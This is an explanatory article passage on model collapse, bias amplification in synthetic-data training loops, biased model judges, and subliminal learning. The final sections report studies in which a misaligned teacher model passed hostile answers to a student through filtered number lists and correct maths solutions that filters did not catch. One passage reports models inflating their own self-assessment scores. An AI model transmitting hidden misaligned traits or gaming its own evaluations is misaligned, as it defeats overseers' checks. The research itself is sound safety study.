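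Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias, so the expected variance stays the same from one generation to the next. But Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls reduce it, since a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75%. A typical run therefore loses variance, while a few runs in which it grows keep the average constant. With 100 samples per generation, a typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13% without it.

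The curve's average drifts too. The first fit is typically off by about 1 cm, and nothing in the loop pulls later fits back towards 170 cm.

Rare items can disappear much faster than the variance shrinks. A word that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 words, and if it is absent, a model that only copies word frequencies can never bring it back. Similarly, a fact that appears once in a large dataset has a 37% chance of being absent from the next dataset if that is a random sample of the same size.

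### Capacity and training

These losses all come from sampling error, which would vanish with unlimited data. Shumailov and colleagues describe two other sources of error that wouldn't.

One source of error is limited model capacity. If the town consists of adults and toddlers, a single bell curve fitted to everybody's height predicts many people of about 130 cm, a height that hardly anyone has. More measurements don't help, because a bell curve has only one hump. But the next statistician fits a bell curve to samples from a bell curve, so without other errors, this error happens only once.

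The other source of error is imperfect training. Even a model that could represent the data exactly may not learn to, because the training procedure favours certain solutions or optimises the wrong objective. This error can recur in every generation. A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help, since it may also fit the random quirks of one sample more closely.

### From church towers to jackrabbits

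A paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known. They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue each 64-token passage with 64 more tokens, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued this way for nine generations, running the whole experiment five times.

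The researchers used perplexity to measure how well each model predicted real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. Training on the real articles had lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept none of the original data, later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher. When they kept a random 10% of it in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. But these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original data.

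Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models mostly wrote text that the first model would have given a high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced.

The way the models generated text probably made the loss of variety worse. The researchers used beam search, which looks for continuations with a high overall probability and, like a low sampling temperature, leaves out less likely ones. Leaving out unlikely moves helped the chess models by removing blunders, but in a repeated loop this kind of filtering also removes rare material that later models need.

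### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens if each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories, then had each model write as many new stories as the original collection contained. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better.

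| Model | First generation | Fourth, old data kept | Fourth, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| The same, writing at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2 design, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

By the tenth generation, replacing old data had raised the small model's loss to 2.91, or 9.85 at the lower temperature. The models that kept old data improved slightly, perhaps because their dataset grew and so they trained for longer. But longer training doesn't explain the whole difference, because the small model's loss still rose to 2.18 by the fourth generation when the researchers replaced the old data with an equally large amount of new output.

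A one-number version of their mathematical argument shows why keeping old data matters. Let w be the true average height and let e_i be the sampling error in generation i, with variance v. The first estimate is w₁ = w + e₁. Under replacement, the second generation's data has the average w₁ + e₂, the third adds e₃, and so on:

w_n = w + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_n.

The errors are independent, so their variances add up and the expected squared error is n·v.

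If the statisticians keep everything, the old data in generation n still has the average w_{n−1}. The new batch has the average w_{n−1} + e_n, but it makes up only 1/n of the total. The new estimate is therefore w_{n−1} + e_n/n, which gives

w_n = w + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + e_n/n.

The expected squared error is v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds (π²/6)v ≈ 1.64v. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same result for linear regression, where v becomes σ²d/(T − d − 1). Here σ² is the noise variance, d the number of inputs and T the number of examples per generation.

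| Training data | Error after 10 generations | After 100 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 10v | 100v | No limit |
| Newest model's output, in ever larger batches | 2.93v | 5.19v | No limit |
| All batches, including the original | 1.55v | 1.63v | 1.64v |

Keeping the old data limits the damage, but it doesn't improve on the first estimate, whose error was v. The imaginary people contain no new information about the town, as the data processing inequality implies. In an experiment with pictures of faces, some variety was lost even though the old data was kept. The generated faces still differed in major ways, but details such as glasses became rarer.

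### Does the loop match real training?

In *Comments on Shumailov et al*, Rylan Schaeffer, who worked on that study, objects that the *Nature* experiments don't resemble the way companies train large models. The researchers threw away all or most of their data in each generation and kept the dataset the same size. Meta's Llama models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, then 2 trillion, then 15 trillion, and the older web data is still available after a model is trained. Even in the experiment that discarded less, 90% of the data was new model output each time. Schaeffer reran the bell-curve simulation with the old data kept, and it didn't collapse. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* reports the same for the further training of language models.

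This is a strong objection to predictions that training on web data will soon make new models useless. It is less reassuring about training in general, because a developer who trains a model only on its own latest answers does replace the data.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. They found that even 1% synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving a model. With plenty of data, the synthetic part adds an error of roughly

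p₂² · tr(Δ),

where p₂ is the synthetic share of the data and tr(Δ) measures how far the pattern in the synthetic data is from the real one.

Suppose 1% of the recorded heights come from a faulty generator whose heights average 180 cm instead of 170. The overall average is then 170.1 cm, however many records there are. The bad records contribute a squared error of 0.01² × 10² = 0.01. The squared random error from measuring n people is 100/n, so the bad records hardly matter until there are about 10,000 records. Beyond that, adding more of the same mixture barely helps.

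The result shows that real data can't fully dilute a consistent error unless the share of bad data shrinks towards zero. It doesn't mean that 1% synthetic data ruins a model. It also applies to data from people, because Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that departs from the real distribution as synthetic. Heights that people recorded with their shoes on would have the same effect.

Dohmatob and colleagues' result is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' proof, because an error can stay below a limit without ever falling to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error keeps growing over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows.

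### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Some researchers say a model has collapsed only if its error grows without limit, while others count any increase over the error of a model trained on real data. Others define collapse as vanishing variance, the loss of rare cases, or output that the real data would never contain.

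In one image-generation experiment, the model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, because the model had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

The height example is just as ambiguous. When all the data is kept, the error is stable, at 1.63v after 100 generations. But 100 batches of real measurements would have reduced it to v/100, so the error with synthetic data is about 160 times larger.

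Even for a bell curve, the result depends on whether we average over many runs or look at single runs. With the corrected variance estimate, the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit, because increasingly rare runs with enormous errors drive up the average. Yet *Context Collapse* (2026) lists the distance as converging in almost every run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for judging single runs, since a company can't afford to train a large model many times and average the results.

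Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic rise in average error unlikely if old data remains available, but they expect models to lose some rare material. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in a sample, the expected number of generations before total collapse, when only one item remains, is proportional to the sample size times the entropy (variety) of the original data. For web text, they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. However, a rare fact can vanish in the first generation, and its loss may barely change the average error. Such losses could most affect small groups of people, because the data already contains little about them.

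### Several models and inherited weights

Most of this work follows one model learning from its own output, but text on the web comes from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models and data sources as points, with an arrow from each one to the models that learn from it. Under their assumptions, a model collapses exactly when it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that gets no data from a stable source.

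For example, model A might learn only from itself, while model B learns from A and from an encyclopedia. A drifts without limit and makes B drift too, even though half of B's data comes from the encyclopedia. If A also learned from B, it would learn from the encyclopedia indirectly, and both models would stay stable. A stable source doesn't have to be accurate, since a model that nobody updates counts as one. The proofs cover linear regression and a wider class of statistical models. The researchers also ran experiments with small images but didn't test large language models.

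The outcome also depends on whether each generation starts afresh. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) ran a loop for 50 generations on 1,000 short passages about software, mixing real and synthetic text. Every generation restarted from the same base model in one version, and continued from the previous generation's weights (the model's trained parameters) in the other. The researchers converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then measured the logarithm of the volume over which these lists spread.

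This measure fell by 151 with restarts and by 1,537 without them. Spread over 384 dimensions, this means that a typical dimension lost about a third of its variation with restarts and about 98% without them. However, a more conservative measure in the same paper fell by 142 with restarts and by only 2 without them. Gu and colleagues say the conservative measure can miss early losses, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely too much on the exact figures, which come from a single dataset.

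Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no leading model whose pretraining had continued from its predecessor's weights, so the worse version isn't typical of pretraining. Self-play and RLVR do carry weights forward, but they use rewards that this loop lacks. It is also unclear whether a trait that passes from a teacher to its student would survive many such rounds. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) consider this question worth investigating.

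### A loop with a flawed verifier

A verifier can turn the loop from one that loses information into one that gains it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when the verifier is imperfect. In their mathematical model, it accepts or rejects each synthetic example according to whether the example fits its own approximate knowledge, and the next model learns only from accepted examples. With θ_k for the model's estimate after k rounds and θ_c for the centre of the verifier's knowledge, they prove that

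E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^(2k) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + sampling noise,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise disappears and the model ends up at θ_c, whether or not θ_c is correct.

Suppose the true average height is still 170 cm, the model starts with an estimate of 169, and the verifier rejects heights that are implausible for an average of 172. If each round moves the model 20% closer to the verifier, and we ignore sampling noise, the estimates are as follows:

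| Round | Model's average (cm) | Error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 169.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 169.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 170.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 171.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 172.0 | 2.0 |

The first two rounds look successful, so someone who stopped there would recommend the method. A stricter verifier of this kind leads to the same final value, 172, only sooner. Repeating a check can therefore build in a consistent mistake, and a second round doesn't help if the verifier always passes the same wrong answers.

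Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own pictures. A second network selected the most realistic 10% for each digit. With a selector that had seen 60,000 real images, the generator's error score reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without selection, the pictures got much worse. With weaker selectors, the generator stopped improving early or declined. The successful loop drew on more than the 500 examples, because the selector passed on some of what it had learned from the other images. The selector also rejected too many of the digit shapes that were hard for the generator to draw, which limited variety.

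A verifier can be too strict even when it has the correct answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studied a verifier that accepts an answer if it lies within a chosen distance of the correct value. A tighter limit makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When training could update only some of the model's parameters, tightening the limit first reduced the error and then increased it. Moderate randomness in the answers also helped, because a model that always repeats its current best estimate gives the verifier little to choose from. When training could update all the parameters and the limit was tight enough relative to this randomness, the effect of the model's initial error shrank by a constant factor each round.

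With a biased verifier, the loop's own statistics can look good while the model gets worse. As the estimate moves from 170 to 172 cm, the verifier accepts more of the model's output, so the acceptance rate rises along with the error. Measuring more people in the town would reveal the mistake.

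## Which human biases pass into generated data?

A biased verifier can lead a training loop away from the truth, but a language model can produce skewed data even without a biased verifier, because it has learned many associations from human text. Suppose 70% of the nurses in a collection of stories are women and 30% are men, and a model trained on the stories learns these shares exactly. Whether the model's own stories keep this split depends on how it chooses between a woman and a man for each nurse.

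### Copying a skew and enlarging it

At a sampling temperature of 1, the model writes about a female nurse 70% of the time. At temperature τ, an option with probability p and a single alternative gets the new probability

p′ = p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ)).

With τ = 0.5, this gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5%. If a second model learns that share exactly and writes at the same temperature, its share is 96.7%, and a third model's is 99.9%.

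| Women among the nurses | τ = 2 | τ = 1 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| First model's stories | 60.4% | 70% | 71.9% | 84.5% |
| Second model's | 55.3% | 70% | 74.0% | 96.7% |
| Third model's | 52.6% | 70% | 76.2% | 99.9% |

In terms of odds, the skew starts at 7 to 3. Each round raises the odds to the power 1/τ, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them. An even split has odds of 1, which squaring leaves unchanged, so a low temperature can enlarge a skew but can't create one. This is the same voting effect that removes random blunders from chess. A high temperature shrinks the skew but also makes misspellings and nonsense more common.

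Even at a temperature of 1, the share of female nurses stays the same only on average. If each model learns only from a limited sample of the previous model's stories, sampling error eventually removes one sex. About 70% of such loops end with only female nurses and 30% with only male nurses.

### Chains that return to what the learner expects

The calculation above assumes that each model learns exactly what its data contains. Real learners also bring expectations. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied chains in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced, a process called iterated learning. Their learners start with a prior, the probability P(h) they give to each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, they update it by Bayes' rule:

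P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) P(h).

Each learner then picks a hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities and uses it to produce new data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as this chain grows, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the chain began with.

For example, learners might consider whether most nurses in a town are women or most are men. Each learner reaches a conclusion and writes one story about a nurse for the next learner, and the nurse's sex matches that conclusion 90% of the time. All the learners start out 80% confident that most nurses are women, but the first story comes from a town where most are men. The first learner concludes "mostly women" with probability 37%, the second with 57%, the fifth with 77% and the tenth with 80%. By then, the first story has practically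 no influence. Longer stories would slow this drift, but the probability would still settle at 80%.

If every learner adopts the likeliest hypothesis instead of sampling one, the chain can cancel a moderate expectation or turn a strong one into a certainty. With the 80% prior in this example, each learner believes the latest story, so the chain spends half its time on each hypothesis. With a 95% prior, a learner concludes "mostly women" even after reading about a male nurse, and so does every learner after that.

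A language model gets most of its expectations from human text. If the theory applies, a developer could start a loop with perfectly balanced stories and still see the stereotype return, unless fresh evidence keeps entering it.

### Testing the drift on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran 100 chains of 12 rounds on GPT-4 without retraining it. In one task, they gave it the results of ten coin flips, asked it to estimate the coin's chance of heads, and used that estimate to simulate the next round's ten flips. The chains began with chances of 30%, 50% or 70%, but most of the final estimates were close to 0 or 100%. People's estimates had followed a similar pattern in earlier studies, although the researchers could compare the two only by looking at published graphs.

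This is weak evidence that GPT-4 learned its expectation about coins from people. A program that repeated the share of heads it had just seen would also drift to 0 or 100%, because ten flips are a small sample. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) also points out that the method assumes a model samples from its beliefs, while some of a model's choices are effectively deterministic.

Zhu and Griffiths made a more direct check with questions about whether a protein affects a gene. They used the expectations recovered from the chains to predict GPT-4's answers to separate questions. This improved only slightly on predictions that assumed no expectations. The correlation with GPT-4's answers rose from 0.85 to 0.86 when the protein might activate the gene, and from 0.72 to 0.79 when it might block it.

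Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, found a clearer drift when a model invented acronyms and used its own latest output as examples for the next round. Language models tend to favour common words. The share of acronyms that were common words was between 10% and 50% at the start, depending on the run, and between 44% and 98% at the end. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that weren't common words, the final share was between 22% and 50%. Filtering the examples can therefore limit a bias, provided somebody has noticed it.

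Those experiments did not change the models' parameters. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, retrained 7-billion-parameter models on their output for ten generations, starting each generation from the same base model. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar forms. One chain began with ordinary text and ended with a score of 0.31. Another began with very regular artificial text, which scored 0.52, and ended at 0.33. The similar final scores are consistent with a drift towards the base model's tendencies, but a general loss of quality could also produce them.

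### Photographs and their labels

A model that labels photographs can exaggerate a skew in a single step. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of pictures of female health workers that don't show whether each woman is a nurse or a doctor. If two thirds are nurses, a model that always picks the most likely label calls all of them nurses. Once people post those labels online, a later model may learn from them.

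Taori and Hashimoto prove that such a loop can stay stable. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model, the total change in the skew is at most

((m + k)/m) · δ,

where δ is the most that one round of training can change it on average. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset does. If δ is 1 percentage point and the model labels 80% of the new examples, the skew can never grow by more than 5 points. If people label half of them, the limit is 2 points.

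The researchers tested this on photographs of activities such as cooking. They looked at activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were labelled female, with an overall share of about 70%. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, before any of its labels had been added to the training data. After 16 rounds in which models labelled 80% of the new pictures, the figure was 97%. About three quarters of the increase therefore came from ordinary training on human labels, and the feedback loop added the rest. In activities where most people were men, the predictions shifted towards "male".

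The skew in a different image model hardly changed. Half its training pictures showed dogs, and the share it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds. Some classifiers that fit their training data very closely produce labels in roughly the same proportions as the data, even though they don't pick labels at random.

Generated data can be less biased than the data the model was trained on. In a collection of sentences chosen for an experiment on offensive language, 23% were toxic, but a small language model trained on them produced toxic text 14.5% of the time. After 13 rounds with beam search, which favours likely continuations, the share fell to 11.5%. With a method closer to random sampling, it stayed at 14.5%.

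### Loops with little human data

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied harsher loops, in which every new model learned only from its predecessors' output. In one set of experiments, each classifier learned from generated pictures of digits labelled by the previous classifier. The researchers coloured the digits to create two artificial groups. Across 40 generations, accuracy fell by 10% to 15%. On one dataset, two measures of unequal treatment rose by about 0.2 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

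When the picture generators also learned from each other, whole groups could disappear. In a chain trained on celebrity faces, the minority group's share of the pictures fell to zero. But the category that took over wasn't always the one that dominated the original data. In one digit experiment, the pictures gradually turned into something like an 8. The researchers had arbitrarily made the digits 5 to 9 the favoured class, which includes 8, so that class took over while the two colour groups stayed fairly balanced. This bias came from the shapes of superimposed digits, not from human prejudice.

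Taori and Hashimoto kept the old data in their feedback loops and added new human labels every round. Wyllie and colleagues ran loops on purely synthetic data, and these did more damage. When they used half real data, the images deteriorated much more slowly.

They also found that a developer could easily miss the damage, because each classifier appeared to be nearly 100% accurate and to treat the groups almost equally when it was measured against its predecessor's labels. The extent of the drift was visible only when the classifier was compared with labels from outside the loop.

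### Biographies and the gender gap

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for a similar effect in text. They trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on 27,752 short human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on those, and repeated this for five rounds. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote a complete biography after seeing three real ones.

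After each round, the model had to pick the right profession for real biographies from two options, such as nurse and physician. For each profession c, the gender gap is

EO_c = (share of men identified correctly) − (share of women identified correctly).

The paper defines the overall measure as the average of the squared gaps, so a score of 13.18 doesn't mean a gap of 13.18 percentage points. The table compares this measure with the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%. In these runs, each round continued from the previous round's weights.

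| Round | Gender gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 13.18 | 42.1 | 13.18 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 42.0 | 16.36 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.5 | 18.82 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.5 | 15.64 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.8 | 13.93 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.1 | 13.45 | 24.6 |

In the seeded run, the gender gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38. The model became worse at recognizing male nurses relative to female ones, and female professors relative to male ones. Human data had already contributed to the gap, which was 10.32 before the model trained on any of the biographies.

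The few-shot gap rose to 18.82 and then fell almost back to where it started. The fall probably doesn't mean that the model became fairer, because the gap between men and women would also disappear if the model guessed at random on everything. By the last round, it was guessing on MMLU, and its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of declining quality appear. They base this partly on perplexity, which improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the seeded run. But they measured it on each round's training data, which the model had largely written itself. The improvement may only mean that the text was becoming more predictable, much as Wyllie and colleagues' classifiers looked accurate when compared with their predecessors.

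The MMLU scores give the claim some support. After one seeded round, the gap had grown by 2.66 while MMLU had barely changed. When the researchers restarted training each round instead of continuing from the previous weights, the seeded gap jumped to 17.51 in the first round with no loss on MMLU. The timing is less clear in later rounds. The largest increase in the table came in the fourth seeded round, when MMLU had already fallen by more than six points. With restarts, the gap also dropped from 17.40 to 14.15 in one round and rose to 18.34 in the next, so changes of a few points may be noise.

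Other measures of bias also gave mixed results. On a test of gender stereotypes, the seeded model preferred the stereotyped sentence 57.8% of the time before training on synthetic data and 55.6% at the end. On another benchmark, its bias score doubled. The experiment shows that a small model's gender gap can grow when it trains on its own output, but not that the gap is a reliable early warning or that large models behave the same way.

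### Reasoning errors from human text

Besides stereotypes, the training text contains human reasoning errors, such as expecting a coin to land tails after five heads. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces the cognitive biases of language models to pretraining, though later training can shift them. If so, replacing the later training examples with synthetic ones can change how often an error appears without removing its source. A teacher model can also introduce such errors into a student model's training data even when the prompt doesn't suggest them.

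Forecasting errors offer some evidence that language models inherit human biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between the errors of language models and those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT's release. Those forecasters couldn't have copied ChatGPT, so the paper concludes that the models inherited people's biases from their training data. That is plausible, but a surprising event can mislead both people and models, even if neither learned from the other.

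Developers can filter out some of these errors more easily than others. They can use a short program to reject a solution that gets a coin's probability wrong, but no program today can detect whether a forecast puts too much weight on last week's news.

### Judges that prefer model-written text

When a task has no exact answer, developers often use another language model to decide which generated examples to keep. The judge can then add preferences of its own. Suppose half of a model's answers use bullet points and half use plain paragraphs. If a judge accepts 80% of the bulleted answers and 40% of the plain ones, bulleted answers make up 67% of what the next model learns from. If this repeats with a fresh set of answers each time, the share becomes 80%, then 89%. Each round multiplies the odds by

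(acceptance rate for bullets) / (acceptance rate for paragraphs) = 2.

Unlike a low temperature, a judge can create a skew where there was none.

Real model judges have such preferences. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared two people with five model judges on 30 pairs of answers. Four of the models chose the version with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The study is very small, and one of the two people was its first author, but the gaps are large.

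Model judges may also favour text written by models. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, with the AI stories scoring significantly higher on only two of 11 aspects of creativity. A model judge rated the AI stories much more highly and gave all of them full marks for originality. The stories weren't labelled as human or AI, so the judge must have responded to the text itself.

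Labels naming a text's author can also affect an AI judge's scores, but judges don't always favour their own company's models. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed only the stated author of a text. On a text about chess, a Claude judge gave scores 0.77 points higher when the label named a rival company's model. A Gemini judge scored another text 0.28 lower when the label named a rival.

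A judge's biases can grow over repeated rounds. In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), models criticized and revised their own answers over ten rounds, and the scores they gave themselves rose faster than the answers' actual quality. When Ren and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, ranked for helpfulness by another model, the answers grew steadily longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth with little loss of helpfulness, but a stronger instruction made the answers less helpful.

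Some of these preferences aren't human biases. The readers in the Markdown study didn't share the judges' preference for formatting, so using such judges to filter a dataset would add a skew that its human sources didn't have.

### Choosing a different balance

Generated data can also correct a skew. A developer with 70 stories about female nurses and 30 about male ones could have a program swap the sexes in each story and add the new versions to the dataset, giving 100 of each kind. A model that learned this even split exactly would keep it at any sampling temperature, although associations from pretraining might pull later generations back towards the stereotype.

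*Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes methods that constrain a generator to produce fair data from unfair records. It also warns that fair-looking data doesn't guarantee fair predictions. For instance, men and women might be accepted equally often in a synthetic set of job applications, but a model trained on it could still learn to penalize career breaks. If breaks are more common among real women than among women in the synthetic data, the model will reject more women.

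Wyllie and colleagues tested a correction inside their feedback loops. For most datasets, they drew a pool of 125 pictures for every 100 they needed, then tried to select equal numbers from each combination of group and label. With four combinations, the target was 25 of each. If one combination made up only 10% of the pool, there were only about 12 examples to select, and they filled the remaining places at random.

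In the chains of classifiers, the correction reduced unequal treatment on the coloured digits and the celebrity faces. On one digit dataset, the groups' error rates began to diverge again after generation 15, while the shares of each group that got the favourable label kept converging. An error meant a departure from the original labels, which favoured one group, so labelling the groups more equally counted as making errors. On a dataset with seven racial groups, the correction didn't improve fairness, because the first generator rarely produced acceptable pictures of anyone who wasn't white.

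Wyllie and colleagues chose equal shares as the target, and they say that no distribution can neutrally or objectively determine the best mix. The target is therefore a design assumption, just like a reward. If nine in ten nurses in a country are women, an even split between men and women would suit stories meant to show children that anyone can become a nurse, but it would mislead a planner who wanted to know how many nurses are men.

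A correction can also make a model much worse in other ways. Taori and Hashimoto trained a small language model five times as long as usual, so that it nearly memorized its data and its output resembled random sampling more closely. After 13 rounds, its texts contained 0.8 quotation marks on average, compared with 5.7 without the correction. But it also became far worse at predicting new text, on which its perplexity rose from 32 to 599.

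### Habits that need human examples

A system that never sees human examples can't copy people's habits from them. AlphaZero didn't learn which chess openings were fashionable. The network trained on programs in a variant of Brainfuck had no words for nurses or surgeons, so it couldn't associate either job with a sex.

This doesn't apply to a language model that sets its own problems, as R-Zero does. Such a model has already learned from human examples, even if the prompt asking it for a story includes none.

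A habit that looks human doesn't have to come from people, though. Early in training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, probably because a captured stone is an obvious gain, and it takes more experience to see how the capture might weaken its position later.

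## Does it matter which model made the data?

A developer can detect stereotypes in the text of generated stories, for example by counting the female nurses. But a student model can also acquire a trait from the teacher model that generated its data, even when the data doesn't mention that trait. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Two datasets can therefore look equally harmless and still affect a student differently, depending on which model wrote them.

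### Owls in lists of numbers

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. They then had it continue 30,000 short number sequences. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these, without telling it anything about owls. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

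Practice with numbers doesn't explain the change, because lists from a teacher with no favourite animal caused no comparable shift. Lists from teachers that favoured other animals often made the student less likely to choose owls. In the main experiment, the student moved towards its teacher's choice for all ten animals and trees.

More worrying traits passed on too. Earlier work had shown that training a model to write insecure code makes it broadly misaligned, so that it sometimes gives hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues used such a model as a teacher and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. They also had it solve school maths problems and kept only solutions that reached the right answer and that another model judged harmless.

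| What the student trained on | Trait | Before | After | Students of control teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Naming the owl | 12% | Over 60% | No comparable rise |
| Number lists | Misaligned answers | 0% | Nearly 10% | Under 1% |
| Correct mathematics solutions | Misaligned answers | About 0% | About 8% | Under 1% |

Favourite animals also passed through short computer programs, even after a filter had removed any program that hinted at the animal.

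The mathematics result matters most for models that learn from machine-made data, because a verifier that checks only the answers can't be relied on to keep out the teacher's other traits.

This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The lists must contain some information about owls, since the student had no other source. Picking one animal out of 50 takes less than 6 bits, and 10,000 lists can easily hold that much. But most readers can't use the information. People who inspected the data found no sign of the trait, and a model that tried to identify it did no better than chance. Even GPT-4.1 nano didn't pick up the preference when it read the lists in its prompt instead of training on them.

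### Why a shared starting point helps

Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is u, and its tendency to write the number 7 is u + v. Training a teacher to like owls raises u to 0.1, so its tendency to write 7 also rises to 0.1. A student whose parameters also start at 0 then learns only to match the teacher's tendency to write 7. Standard training raises u and v equally, so both end at 0.05. The student now likes owls half as much as the teacher, although it never trained on anything about owls.

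The outcome depends on how the student works. If its tendency to write 7 were v − u, the same training would lower u to −0.05 and reduce the student's preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this for a teacher and student that start with identical parameters. Let Δ_T be the direction in which the teacher's parameters moved, ε the small size of that move, and ∇f(x) the effect of each parameter on the output for input x. For a model with one output and an error measured by squared differences, the student's first training step is, to a close approximation, proportional to

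Δ_S = ε E[(∇f(x) · Δ_T) ∇f(x)].

Multiplying by the teacher's direction gives

Δ_S · Δ_T = ε E[(∇f(x) · Δ_T)²] ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. If a small step made the teacher better at praising owls, a small enough step by the student will nearly always do the same for the student. The exception is when the product is exactly zero.

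If the two models start with different parameters, the student mostly learns the differences that already existed between them, and the teacher's new trait only slightly changes what the student learns.

The theorem covers one tiny training step on the teacher's complete output probabilities, but real students take many steps on sampled and filtered text. The theorem also gives only the direction of the student's change, not its size, so it doesn't predict that the change will be large enough to notice.

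An experiment with small image classifiers shows that the change can be large. The teacher and student networks each had ten outputs, one per digit, and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained to recognise handwritten digits. The student was trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet it could then recognise digits with high accuracy. This worked well only when the student started from the same initial parameters as the teacher.

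Language models followed a similar pattern. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which were reportedly built from the same starting model, each picked up the other's preferences when trained on numbers the other had generated. This didn't happen reliably with other pairs of different models.

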